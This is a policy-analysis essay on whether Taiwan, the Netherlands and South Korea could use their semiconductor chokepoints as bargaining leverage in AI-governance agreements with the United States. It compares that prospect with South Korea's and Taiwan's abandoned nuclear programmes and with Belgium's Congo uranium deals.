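# Semiconductor Chokepoints as Bargaining Leverage for US Allies, Compared with Nuclear-Era Alliances

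## What a chip chokepoint is and what allies would be asked to give up

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence are based on an exchange. A state promises not to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and not to host anyone else's effort to build it. In return, the state gets a benefit such as protection or secure access to the models that other countries build. No government has formally made another this offer. The idea appears in research papers and draft treaties, which often cite the same precedent, the Cold War arrangement under which US allies went without nuclear weapons and relied on American ones for protection.

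Unlike most of those Cold War allies, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea host firms that make products frontier AI depends on, including the most advanced processors, the machines that print them, and the memory used alongside them. Their governments might therefore expect more in return for their promise, but they might not get it.

### The nuclear bargain and its AI versions

Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Creedon, 2026) traces it to the mid-1950s, when President Eisenhower proposed moving US nuclear weapons to Europe to help prevent a Soviet attack. The promise also gave allies a reason not to build their own nuclear weapons. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), West Germany,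 Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all considered or began weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s, and Washington relied mostly on security assurances to stop them.

*Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes the trade as one in which the United States provides robust extended deterrence and the ally explicitly renounces nuclear ambitions. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors verify the ally's commitment under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but nobody inspects the American commitment, so an ally has to judge for itself whether a US president would really risk nuclear war on its behalf. Over 30 countries rely on the United States being willing to do so, according to *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Rühle, 2026).

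The AI proposals also ask states to promise to abstain, but they offer different inducements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would deny non-members AI chips and the means of making them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would likewise restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) takes a gentler approach, suggesting that states behind the frontier be given a share of AI resources and technology as a reason to sign.

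Access to advanced chips would be a good incentive for most countries to join a treaty, but a poor one for Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea, because nobody can currently make those chips without them. A treaty that punishes outsiders by withholding the chips relies on these three already being members, so they must be offered something else to join.

Some researchers also doubt the nuclear comparison. *The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI, the research institute that drafted the superintelligence treaty, favors a comparison with a defensive military coalition, in which former rivals join against an urgent shared threat. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On that view, the great powers would need to agree on what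 stability in AI means before they could agree on anything similar.

### From design to data centre

Making one AI processor takes firms in at least six countries. Nvidia's new Rubin accelerator, for example, begins as a design that the US company's engineers draw up with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out and checks circuits too large to draw by hand. US firms dominate chip design, and the leading EDA suppliers, such as Synopsys and Cadence, are also American.

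A lithography machine then uses a mask to project the circuit pattern as light onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where the light strikes. Washing and etching leave the circuit on the wafer. Finer circuits need shorter wavelengths. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines work at 193 nanometres and can produce chips from the 40-nanometre generation down to 7. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines work at 13.5 nanometres and produce chips of the 5-nanometre generation and below.

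The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine in the world, around 70 a year, and its only competitor in DUV immersion is Japan's Nikon. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a 2026 study by Dylan, is the source for these figures. Developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars by some estimates. Much of the skill in running the machines comes only with practice, so ASML sends its own engineers to work alongside the machines. The most-discussed alternative is nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern on instead of projecting it. Canon has worked on nanoimprint for years but hasn't found a stamp that lasts.

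The Dutch monopoly on EUV machines depends on other monopolies. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to use mirrors to steer it through a vacuum. Only the German firm Zeiss makes these mirrors, each of which has hundreds of layers a few nanometres thick. A laser from another German firm, Trumpf, produces the light by striking tin droplets 50,000 times a second. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego. There are about 800 suppliers in all, according to IAI's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026). Dylan notes that the chips that run ASML's equipment are US designs, made with US software.

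Japan's part is harder to measure. Tokyo Electron makes tools that deposit and etch the layers of a chip, and Japanese chemical companies supply much of the photoresist. An anonymous online compilation, pq-cybarg's *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war*, puts the Japanese share of high-end photoresist at about 75%, but that figure is a rough guide at best.

Fabrication is the best-documented step. Nvidia owns no factory for its processors and relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%.

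Those shares probably understate TSMC's hold on AI processors, because they measure revenue from all foundry work. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), the source of the figures, attributes part of the quarter's growth to less advanced parts such as power-management chips. SMIC's 5.4% share is a poor guide to what it could make for Nvidia, because export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. TSMC also does advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

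That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33%, and the US firm Micron 18% (figures are rounded). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion.

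This is a large upheaval for the firms, since SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier. But it hardly matters for South Korea, which would do the negotiating, because the two companies' combined share was 79% in the second quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second quarter of 2026.

The finished accelerators go into data centres. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, November 2025) put the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The United States therefore dominates the first and last steps, while the allies hold the middle ones, though the United States has a foothold in several of those through Micron and Cymer's light sources.

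### When a chokepoint gives leverage

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot replace quickly. Dylan defines it, in terms borrowed from economics, as a central node with low elasticity of demand, meaning that buyers keep buying nearly as much when the price rises. In practice, few substitutes exist, new suppliers struggle to enter, and engineers cannot easily invent an alternative. EUV lithography meets all these conditions. HBM is a weaker case because it has three suppliers, one of them American.

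Leverage is the ability to change another government's decision through what one could withhold or do. A good deal of policy advice confuses it with a chokepoint, which is a fact about a market. Leverage shows only in what a government does differently. If Washington would have made the same decision had ASML been a Texan company, the Netherlands had no leverage over that decision, however many EUV machines ASML made.

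In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used the term "weaponized interdependence" to describe how states exploit central positions in economic networks. Trade and finance tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service that banks use to arrange payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under US and European pressure. *Navigating the Great Game of Chokepoints* (2024), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, finds that states are exploiting such positions more and more.

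In Farrell and Newman's account, the state at the hub is very often the United States. An ally that used a chip chokepoint to extract terms from Washington would be using that leverage against the country with the most hubs of its own. The Dutch research organisation TNO argues in *From containers to the cloud* that control over a node does little harm while dependence is robust and mutual, but becomes dangerous when one side dominates and the other has no alternative. The chip chain looks much like mutual dependence, with American software at one end and Dutch machines in the middle.

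Dylan proposes three conditions that a middle power has to meet before its chokepoint yields meaningful leverage:

1. The stronger power cannot easily substitute the asset.
2. The stronger power would lose more from a cut-off than the holder would.
3. The holder can withstand escalation by the stronger power, at least for as long as the dispute requires.

Escalation can be vertical, meaning harsher measures in the same field, such as cutting ASML off from US parts. It can also be horizontal, meaning a move into another field, such as finance or military protection. A state has escalation dominance when it can do more harm than the other side at each further step. The holder of a chokepoint may gain at first against such a state but end up worse off as the dispute escalates.

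The following chapters use these conditions to assess every case, including the nuclear ones. Dylan derived them from interviews about a single negotiation, in which ASML alone gave the Dutch little leverage, so they were bound to fit that case and need to be tested against others. The costs to each side are also hard to compare. Lost ASML revenue can be measured in euros, but part of the American loss would be falling behind China, which nobody can price with much confidence.

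The holder of a chokepoint only has to hold out long enough for the delay to hurt the United States. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the US lead over China in AI models at around seven months. With a lead that small, even a short interruption might alarm Washington. But the threat would take effect slowly, because the processors already in data centres would keep running and a halt in deliveries of lithography machines would take a long time to reduce the supply of chips.

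### What an ally has to trade

An ally that "uses its chips" in a bargain over AI could be offering any of three things: a promise not to build frontier AI, continued supply to the countries that do build it, or refusal to supply third countries. These differ in how much the ally gives up, and a state can offer one without the others. Canada, for example, could promise not to build frontier models, but it has no EUV machines to withhold. The Netherlands has blocked exports of EUV machines to China without making any promise about its own AI.

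Allies seem at first to give up little by promising to abstain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines AI middle powers as jurisdictions that have significant influence on how AI is used and regulated but host no frontier developer. As of 30 July 2026, even France and Canada met this definition. Their leading firms, Mistral AI and Cohere, train general-purpose models, but published estimates indicate that neither had used enough computing power to reach the frontier threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's AI safety law.

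A promise to abstain from something has little value if the country making it could not do it anyway. Allies' promises not to build nuclear weapons mattered because Washington took seriously the possibility that they would build them. Making it similarly plausible that allies would build frontier AI would be expensive. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow whose case Reed summarises, estimates that a joint frontier effort by a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years. A contributor to Lawfare suggests that Europe aim instead for "AI latency", a term borrowed from nuclear strategy, where a latent state has the means to build a weapon but has not built one. Latency might give a promise to abstain some value without the full cost of a frontier programme.

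Over a longer period, the same promise could become a major sacrifice. States that renounced nuclear arms gave up a weapon, but forgoing frontier AI could mean giving up control over a basic input to the whole economy. Leicht worries that countries without it will remain customers, with little to fall back on if the dominant power later wants their land or a military base. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls it "a big ask" for states to give up so significant a technological advantage. The duration of the deal therefore matters a great deal to an ally, which would want the benefits it receives in return to last at least as long as its promise. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it, with withdrawal possible in extraordinary circumstances.

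Continued supply has the opposite problem, because Washington already has it. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix sell to American customers because it is profitable. A government's offer to let those sales continue adds something only if Washington believes the government might otherwise stop them. The offer therefore contains an implicit threat, and the three conditions determine whether that threat is credible. Chatham House sketches a milder route, in which middle powers commit fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem and receive guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs without building a niche in the supply chain. If loyalty alone can secure those benefits, threatening to use a chokepoint makes sense only if it would secure more.

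Allies have already lost revenue by refusing to supply third countries. The Netherlands has lost billions of dollars in sales to China, according to Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, an opinion piece. Washington is asking for more through Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI and chip supply chains, which calls on partners to coordinate export controls and investment screening. CEPA's *Pax Silica* points out that the United States meanwhile let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that partners need clear incentives, including American money and commitments, which comes close to saying that allies have received too little in return for their restrictions.

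Allied governments would also be bargaining with assets that companies own. ASML owns the designs, the factories and the know-how, while the Dutch government's main tool is its power to license exports. It can stop a machine from leaving for China or, in principle, for Arizona, but it cannot use a licence to make ASML build more machines or serve an American customer first. A government can therefore refuse supply to third countries largely on its own, but on continued supply to an ally it can promise only that it will not block exports.

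The firm's interests may also differ from the state's. A company that earns heavily from China has a strong reason to want broad export licences, and Dylan found that the scale of ASML's Chinese sales in 2023 surprised even the Dutch government. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* makes the general point in its title. Other governments also have a say. Germany can license what Zeiss and Trumpf export, and the United States claims the right to license some of ASML's own sales under export law that can apply to foreign products that use American technology.

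## South Korea and Taiwan give up nuclear weapons programmes, 1974 to 1988

In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection and had no other protector to turn to. Both secretly worked towards nuclear weapons and stopped under American pressure. Neither made anything the United States could not do without, and their main asset was their ability to build a bomb. Declassified US documents show how little a dependent ally could get for giving that up. The documents are much fuller for South Korea.

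### Park Chung-hee and the French contract

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea until 1979, wanted nuclear weapons because he doubted that the Americans would stay. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division, about 20,000 of its 63,000 troops in the country. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, cites research by Se Young Jang that identifies this decision as a major catalyst. Park then launched a secret weapons programme, the 890 Project. The fall of South Vietnam in 1975 gave him another reason to worry.

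Park Chung-hee needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a bomb. Plutonium forms in the fuel of ordinary power reactors, but a country must separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing, before using it in a weapon. A 1956 agreement barred Seoul from enriching or reprocessing American-supplied material without US consent, so his officials looked for other suppliers.

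*The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) traces South Korea's search for a nuclear supplier. Seoul approached American and Japanese companies in January 1972, met US opposition, and turned to France in May. It signed a memorandum with the French atomic energy commission in October 1974 and a contract with Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a reprocessing plant in April 1975. It was also negotiating for Canadian heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium and so would not need enriched fuel from the United States.

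Korean officials called the plant a training facility. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll pointed out to the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted work, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating", according to Burr's summary of their meeting.

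South Korea was still years from a nuclear weapon. In November 1974 the State Department estimated that it could have one by 1980 if it broke international safeguards. An intelligence study two months later concluded that it could have bombs and missiles within ten years. Around the same time Richard Lawless, a CIA officer in Seoul, noted that "something is clearly afoot", according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part II* (2017).

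It is less clear whether Park had firmly decided to build a bomb. The State Department's science bureau thought he might want only the capacity to build one later. In June 1975 Park told *The Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the US nuclear umbrella. Choi and Lee argue that his government used the programme as a bargaining chip and was willing to trade it away.

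### The threats of 1975 and 1976

At first, US officials disagreed about how hard to push. In the spring of 1975, Ambassador Richard Sneider advised against "pussy-footing". But in a secret cable on 4 September, he told Washington he was reluctant to force a confrontation with Park (U.S. Embassy Seoul, 1975). South Korea's deputy prime minister had warned Sneider that a confrontation was likely, and South Korean officials were so afraid of Park's reaction that they had not yet told him about the American request.

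Lodal and Elliott, of the National Security Council staff, told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* that Seoul could probably be talked into deferring the plant, but that its basic incentives to develop weapons would remain. It could find another supplier or eventually build a plant itself. According to Burr, they also criticised the State Department for ignoring both South Korea's need for long-term nuclear guarantees and Washington's inability to provide them.

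Kissinger nevertheless approved asking Seoul to cancel the plant. Seoul refused in September and again on 23 October. Its acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, asked why Washington had not objected to reprocessing in Japan, and offered to let Americans inspect the plant. Sneider answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the border zone with North Korea.

The most concrete American threat concerned financing for a nuclear reactor. South Korea was counting on nuclear power for electricity, and its second US-built reactor, Kori II, depended on credits from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender that finances foreign purchases of American goods. Congressional committees had warned that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless Seoul cancelled the French plant. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, a memo to Kissinger dated 18 November, put the credits at $249 million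 and recommended telling Seoul that the administration would withdraw its request for them.

Their preferred option ruled out breaking existing contracts to supply reactor fuel, ending private nuclear trade, and "threats to our political and security relationship". In practice, the limit on security threats was unclear. Sneider had already warned Lho that an angry Congress might act in many other areas where South Korea needed support, as he reported in the U.S. Embassy Seoul's *ROKG Rejects Our Representations on Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975). The South Korean government relied on American troops and would have understood that these areas might include military support. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the threat plainer in May 1976, after the French deal had collapsed, when he told his South Korean counterpart that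 the United States would review the whole relationship if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons.

Habib and Lord thought the Koreans were partly bluffing and believed the Americans were bluffing too. They also saw that American leverage was weaker wherever South Korea could buy from someone else, so Washington approached the other sellers. Lord and Miller (1975) suggested that Canada use its reactor sales or credits as leverage, in talking points for the acting secretary in *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*.

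France was harder to persuade. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and advanced computers, but Gaullist officials at home favoured nuclear exports, and France had agreed to sell a similar plant to Pakistan. Choi and Lee find that he asked Washington to get Seoul to cancel the contract, which would spare him from breaking it himself. Meanwhile, he withheld approval for the project. In December 1975 the French firm told a Korean nuclear official that Giscard doubted that the plant was for peaceful purposes.

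By 14 January 1976 South Korea's deputy prime minister, Nam, had told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards cancelling the French contract. The State Department (1976) told Ottawa that Nam's major concern was the Canadian reactor agreement, which had to be signed by 26 January. Seoul cancelled the French contract that month. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

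### What Seoul got, and Carter's withdrawal plan

South Korea had tried to settle what it would get in return before cancelling its reprocessing plans. In December 1975 one of its vice ministers asked for details of the nuclear assistance it would receive. The State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975) said Seoul should cancel the plans before discussing those details. Kissinger instructed Sneider to forestall attempts to "extract increasing US commitments". Sneider could mention help with a plant to manufacture reactor fuel, but only as something to explore after cancellation. The department would allow a face-saving concession if Seoul's leaders needed one.

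This sequence removed most of South Korea's bargaining power, because it had much less to withhold once it had cancelled. Officials from the two countries met in February and June 1976 to discuss further nuclear support, but Choi and Lee found no later talks on revising the agreement that restricted reprocessing. In 2025 Seoul was still seeking better terms. Seoul had been expecting the Kori II credits before the dispute began, so much of its reward was the removal of a threat.

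Ford's assurances on troops mattered more. According to scholarship that Choi and Lee describe, his promise to keep American troops and tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea helped persuade Park to stop. Citing a 1978 CIA study, Hayes, Moon and Bruce (2023) report in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* that Park suspended the whole weapons programme in December 1976.

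Jimmy Carter, who had campaigned on withdrawing US ground troops from South Korea, became president the next month. His plan revived the fear that had led South Korea to start the programme, and showed that one president's assurance might not bind the next. In 1977 South Korea's foreign minister told the National Assembly that the country, as a sovereign state, could decide for itself about nuclear weapons if its security required it.

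Carter halted the withdrawal in 1979 with most of the troops still in place. By then US intelligence had raised its estimate of the size of North Korea's army, and many in Congress and the Pentagon opposed the plan. The new estimate and this opposition probably mattered more than fear of a South Korean bomb, although that fear gave opponents another argument.

Seoul also had reactor orders to offer. The Multinational Monitor (1982) describes French, German and American officials lobbying Seoul for their manufacturers, and lists reactor contracts as a major item on Carter's visit in June 1979. The US embassy was pressing hard for Westinghouse. A complete nuclear cut-off would have cost American companies business that French companies would have been glad to take.

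### Taiwan's longer resistance

Taiwan's programme began earlier, after China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History* links the programme to doubts that American deterrence could prevent a Chinese nuclear attack. US officials knew of the effort by June 1966. Its suspension came slowly, and Burr (1999), in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*, presents it as a success for American and international pressure.

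In 1976 the United States confronted Taiwan over what it called "conclusive evidence" that a nuclear facility was trying to acquire reprocessing technology. Taiwan's cabinet responded by publicly renouncing nuclear weapons and reprocessing, according to the Taipei Times (2007). Premier Chiang Ching-kuo made the no-reprocessing pledge in September (Liao 2016, *The position of Taiwan’s military not to develop nuclear weapons stays*).

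American officials did not take his word for it and, according to Burr (2007), secretly pressed Chiang in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Taiwan had strong reasons to comply, because it depended on the United States for arms and for enriched uranium to run its power reactors. But Washington was moving closer to Beijing, which also gave Taiwan strong reasons to keep its options open. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* calls Taiwan a "dependent ally" that nonetheless left Washington unsure whether it had stopped weapons work. In 1978 the US embassy concluded that Taiwan was keeping the weapons "option open", according to the National Security Archive.

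Taiwan's earlier pledge did not secure its relationship with the United States. On 1 January 1979 the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and a year later it ended the mutual defence treaty. Perhaps no nuclear concession could have prevented this, since the Carter administration wanted China as a partner against the Soviet Union.

Years of pressure had produced promises and some restraint from Taiwan, but weapons-related research continued into the 1980s. In January 1988 the CIA got Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and one of the agency's informants, out of Taiwan. His disclosures gave Washington the evidence it had lacked of what Taiwan was doing. Washington demanded an end to the work, and Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

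The two clients' results look like this:

| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| US troops | Ford promised to keep them; Carter began a withdrawal and then halted it | The last troops left in 1979 |
| Arms | US military aid and sales continued | US sales continued after recognition ended |
| Reactors | US finance for Kori II and a Canadian reactor | US-supplied power reactors |
| Fuel | Continued US supply, but no reprocessing | Continued US supply, but no reprocessing |
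| Assurances | Continued protection, with doubts under Carter | Loss of the defence treaty |

The clients already had or expected most of these items. Military aid and arms sales also had purposes unrelated to the nuclear dispute, so not all of them should be counted as given in exchange for restraint.

### Threats, sanctions and reassurance

Political scientists disagree about what makes an ally give up a nuclear programme. The simplest view is that protection removes the need for a bomb. But an ally might accept protection and continue its programme anyway, in case the protector leaves. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's experience between 1954 and 1969 that the protector may also have to threaten military abandonment. An ally that continues its programme then risks losing its protection during the dangerous years before the bomb is ready.

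South Korea only partly fits this account. Kissinger's advisers deliberately left the security relationship out of their formal threats in November 1975, and Seoul cancelled the French contract two months later. Rumsfeld's warning, which fits Gerzhoy's account much better, came before Park suspended the wider programme. The threat of abandonment may therefore explain the end of the weapons work better than the end of the reprocessing deal. The two are hard to separate, though, because Park did not need an explicit threat to know that he might lose American protection.

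Alexander Lanoszka gives less weight to coercion. He stresses that American troops on an ally's soil make a guarantee believable, and that preventing a programme is easier than stopping one. South Korea's programme did begin after a troop withdrawal. He also finds that once a programme is under way, economic and technological dependence works better than military threats, which matches the use of the Kori II credits. Reassurance alone explains South Korea's decision less well, because in 1975 the State Department refused to settle the details of its nuclear help until Seoul had cancelled.

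Nicholas Miller emphasises sanctions, arguing that governments that depend on the United States and expect punishment usually never start a programme. The known programmes therefore tend to be those of leaders who underestimated the risk. Habib and Lord's memo supports this view, since they thought Park's government expected Washington to back down and provide the reactor loans. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that what works depends on the ally's strength. Threats to withdraw protection can stop a weak ally, but a strong one needs reassurance because it could finish a bomb without its patron. By that standard, both Seoul and Taipei were weak.

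Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* finds more generally that governments are most likely to give up enrichment and reprocessing if they see their relationship with Washington as vital and believe that fuel-making would endanger it. This finding fits both South Korea and Taiwan.

These theories concentrate on the patron and the client, but Choi and Lee make a good case that the supplier was decisive. South Korea held out while it believed France would deliver reprocessing technology, and gave up once it became clear that France would not. The technology was close to a chokepoint, because few countries would sell it and Seoul could not quickly replace them. Washington could not control this chokepoint alone, but could use it against South Korea with French and Canadian cooperation.

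### What power the clients had

In "The Big Influence of Small Allies" (1971), Robert Keohane argued that weak allies often influenced the United States more than their size suggested. They could bargain formally with Washington, work through separate parts of the US government such as the military, or appeal to American public opinion and private interests. Their influence was greatest when American leaders believed an alliance was too important to lose. An ally could then gain from being needy or difficult, because Washington feared the consequences of refusing it.

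The Korean documents show that Seoul had influence over Washington. Sneider proposed asking Park for a two- or three-year delay while acknowledging South Korea's interest in a future nuclear option. Kissinger's advisers objected that this might expose Washington to blackmail over withdrawing its troops. They saw a similar risk if the plant went ahead under inspection, because an indefinite US military presence could become "hostage" to Seoul's terms for not building a bomb.

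But South Korea's influence came from its ability to unsettle Japan and China and to embarrass an American president in front of Congress. It had nothing to withhold that the United States needed to buy. Of Dylan's three conditions for leverage, Seoul arguably met the first, because nobody else could give up a South Korean bomb on its behalf. It failed the other two because losing American protection would have hurt South Korea far more than a South Korean bomb would have hurt the United States, and because Park could not have withstood a long dispute over both the country's defence and its power stations.

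Using the threat also hurt Park's standing with the United States. Hayes and colleagues conclude from embassy cables that his interest in nuclear weapons made him look unpredictable, even dangerous, to American policymakers, who came to see him as a client they needed to restrain. The programme got Washington's attention, but American officials devoted much of that attention to cutting off his suppliers.

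## Belgium and the uranium of the Congo in the 1940s and 1950s

Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, Belgium had a material the United States needed to buy, uranium. Its colony in the Congo contained the richest known uranium mine in the world, which supplied most of the uranium the United States acquired for its first atomic bombs. For about a decade Belgium held something close to a chokepoint, and US officials recorded in detail how it sought compensation for the uranium.

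### Ore for the first bombs

The Shinkolobwe mine belonged to the Belgian company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga. Its best ore contained 65% or more uranium oxide, while miners elsewhere considered 0.03% good. Demand for uranium before the war was so low that the company closed the mine in 1937 and supplied customers from its stocks. In 1940 the company's director, Edgar Sengier, feared that Germany would take the Congo and shipped about 1,250 short tons of ore to New York. According to the National Park Service, that ore was already in a Staten Island warehouse when the US bomb project began. The US Army bought it in 1942, along with rights to 3,000 tons still in the Congo.

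According to *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (Chenoweth, 1997), the wartime bomb programme acquired 18.9 million pounds of uranium oxide, of which 14 million pounds, or 74%, came from Shinkolobwe. Canada's Eldorado mine supplied 12%. The remaining 14% was American, mostly extracted from the waste of vanadium mills in Colorado and Utah. The Congo's share is 68% in another count, which lists ore recovered in Europe separately.

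It is harder to say whether the United States could have built the first bombs without this ore, but the project would probably at least have taken longer. The Army had Congo ore in hand before the Colorado plants started work in 1943. Making the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb took about 24 tonnes of uranium, a tiny part of the total, but the reactors and enrichment plants needed much more to operate.

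### The agreement of September 1944

The stocks would not last, so Britain and the United States wanted Union Minière to reopen the flooded mine. They negotiated in London with Sengier and the Belgian government in exile. The foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, sent the agreed text to the US ambassador on 26 September 1944, a few weeks after Allied troops had liberated Brussels. His government was poorly placed to hold out for better terms from the two countries freeing its territory.

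*The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) sets out the terms. Belgium guaranteed delivery of 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide to the Combined Development Trust, a joint American and British purchasing body. It gave the American and British governments first refusal on all Congo uranium and thorium until the contract was complete and for ten years afterwards. In return, the two governments would help the company get the equipment it needed to reopen the mine. The agreement left the price to the commercial contract, and in 1945 the basic price was $1.45 a pound.

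In Section 9, the American and British governments agreed to let Belgium take part "on equitable terms" if they decided to use the ore as a commercial source of energy. Belgium promised in turn to use the ore for energy only after consulting them and with their agreement.

Belgium had therefore traded all three things that an ally with a chip chokepoint might offer today. It promised continued supply, agreed to keep the ore from other buyers, and accepted an American and British veto over its own use of the ore for energy. Apart from the purchase price and help with the mine, it received a share in an industry that did not yet exist. The other two governments would decide when that industry had begun, and nobody had defined "equitable". The agreement was also a military secret, so Belgium could not easily hold the two governments to it in public.

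### Belgium asks for its share

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 soon prevented Belgium from using the energy clause. It banned exchanges of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that adequate international safeguards existed. Spaak asked for Belgian scientists to visit the United States and join research on these uses, but in February 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall told the US embassy in Brussels that the Act made this impossible.

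The British also argued, as quoted in Marshall (1947), *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium*, that Belgium had a right to share in the commercial use of the ore but not in the research leading up to it. Since nobody had yet decided to use uranium commercially, they reasoned, the clause was not in force. Marshall let his ambassador endorse this reading but told him privately that the American objection rested mainly on the statute. The British reading fits the wording, but it would have left Belgium waiting for an industry while others learned how to build it.

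Secrecy about the Congo's uranium was causing trouble in Brussels. A Belgian memorandum, forwarded in Kirk (1947), *The Ambassador in Belgium to the Secretary of State*, complained that everybody already knew where the uranium went and that the Communists, now in opposition, might ask sharper questions in parliament. In August 1949 Prime Minister Gaston Eyskens told parliament that Belgium had no secret treaty to deliver uranium to any country. This was true only if an "agreement" did not count as a "treaty". His foreign minister, Paul van Zeeland, discussed that distinction with the Belgian ambassador the next month while reading the text in Washington.

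Van Zeeland had come to reopen the terms. He thought the Soviet atomic test, which President Truman had just announced, changed matters. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation* by the State Department's R. Gordon Arneson, van Zeeland mentioned a research reactor in Belgium, or in the Congo if that would be safer, or places for Belgian scientists in the American programme. He stressed that these were only examples and that Belgium would propose nothing that would endanger security.

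Talks followed, and by March 1951 van Zeeland was under pressure from the Belgian Senate. In a note translated in Murphy (1951), *The Ambassador in Belgium to the Secretary of State*, he warned that his government could not keep the country in uncertainty indefinitely. He was asking for help with a domestic problem and did not threaten in the note to stop ore shipments.

### The argument over price in 1951

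By then the Belgians also wanted money for the Congo's social and economic programmes and its defences. In the U.S. Department of State's April *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*, the two governments refused to pay for such programmes through uranium. They offered $8 million over four years for atomic research in Belgium, or about 40 cents for each pound of oxide they expected to buy.

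They defended the price as fair. It had more than doubled since 1945, to $3.40 a pound, and would reach $3.90 in mid-1951. They were also putting $13 million into the mine and its surroundings. They argued that uranium had no world market, so its price had to start from the cost of production. But there was no market partly because the 1944 agreement gave two governments first refusal on all the uranium the Congo produced. Belgium dominated supply but had allowed its customers to act as a single buyer.

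The two governments also argued that American atomic weapons, which had cost billions of dollars, already protected Belgium. In effect, they counted extended deterrence as part of the payment. Belgium would presumably have had that protection anyway as a NATO member, so it was a weak reason to accept less for the ore.

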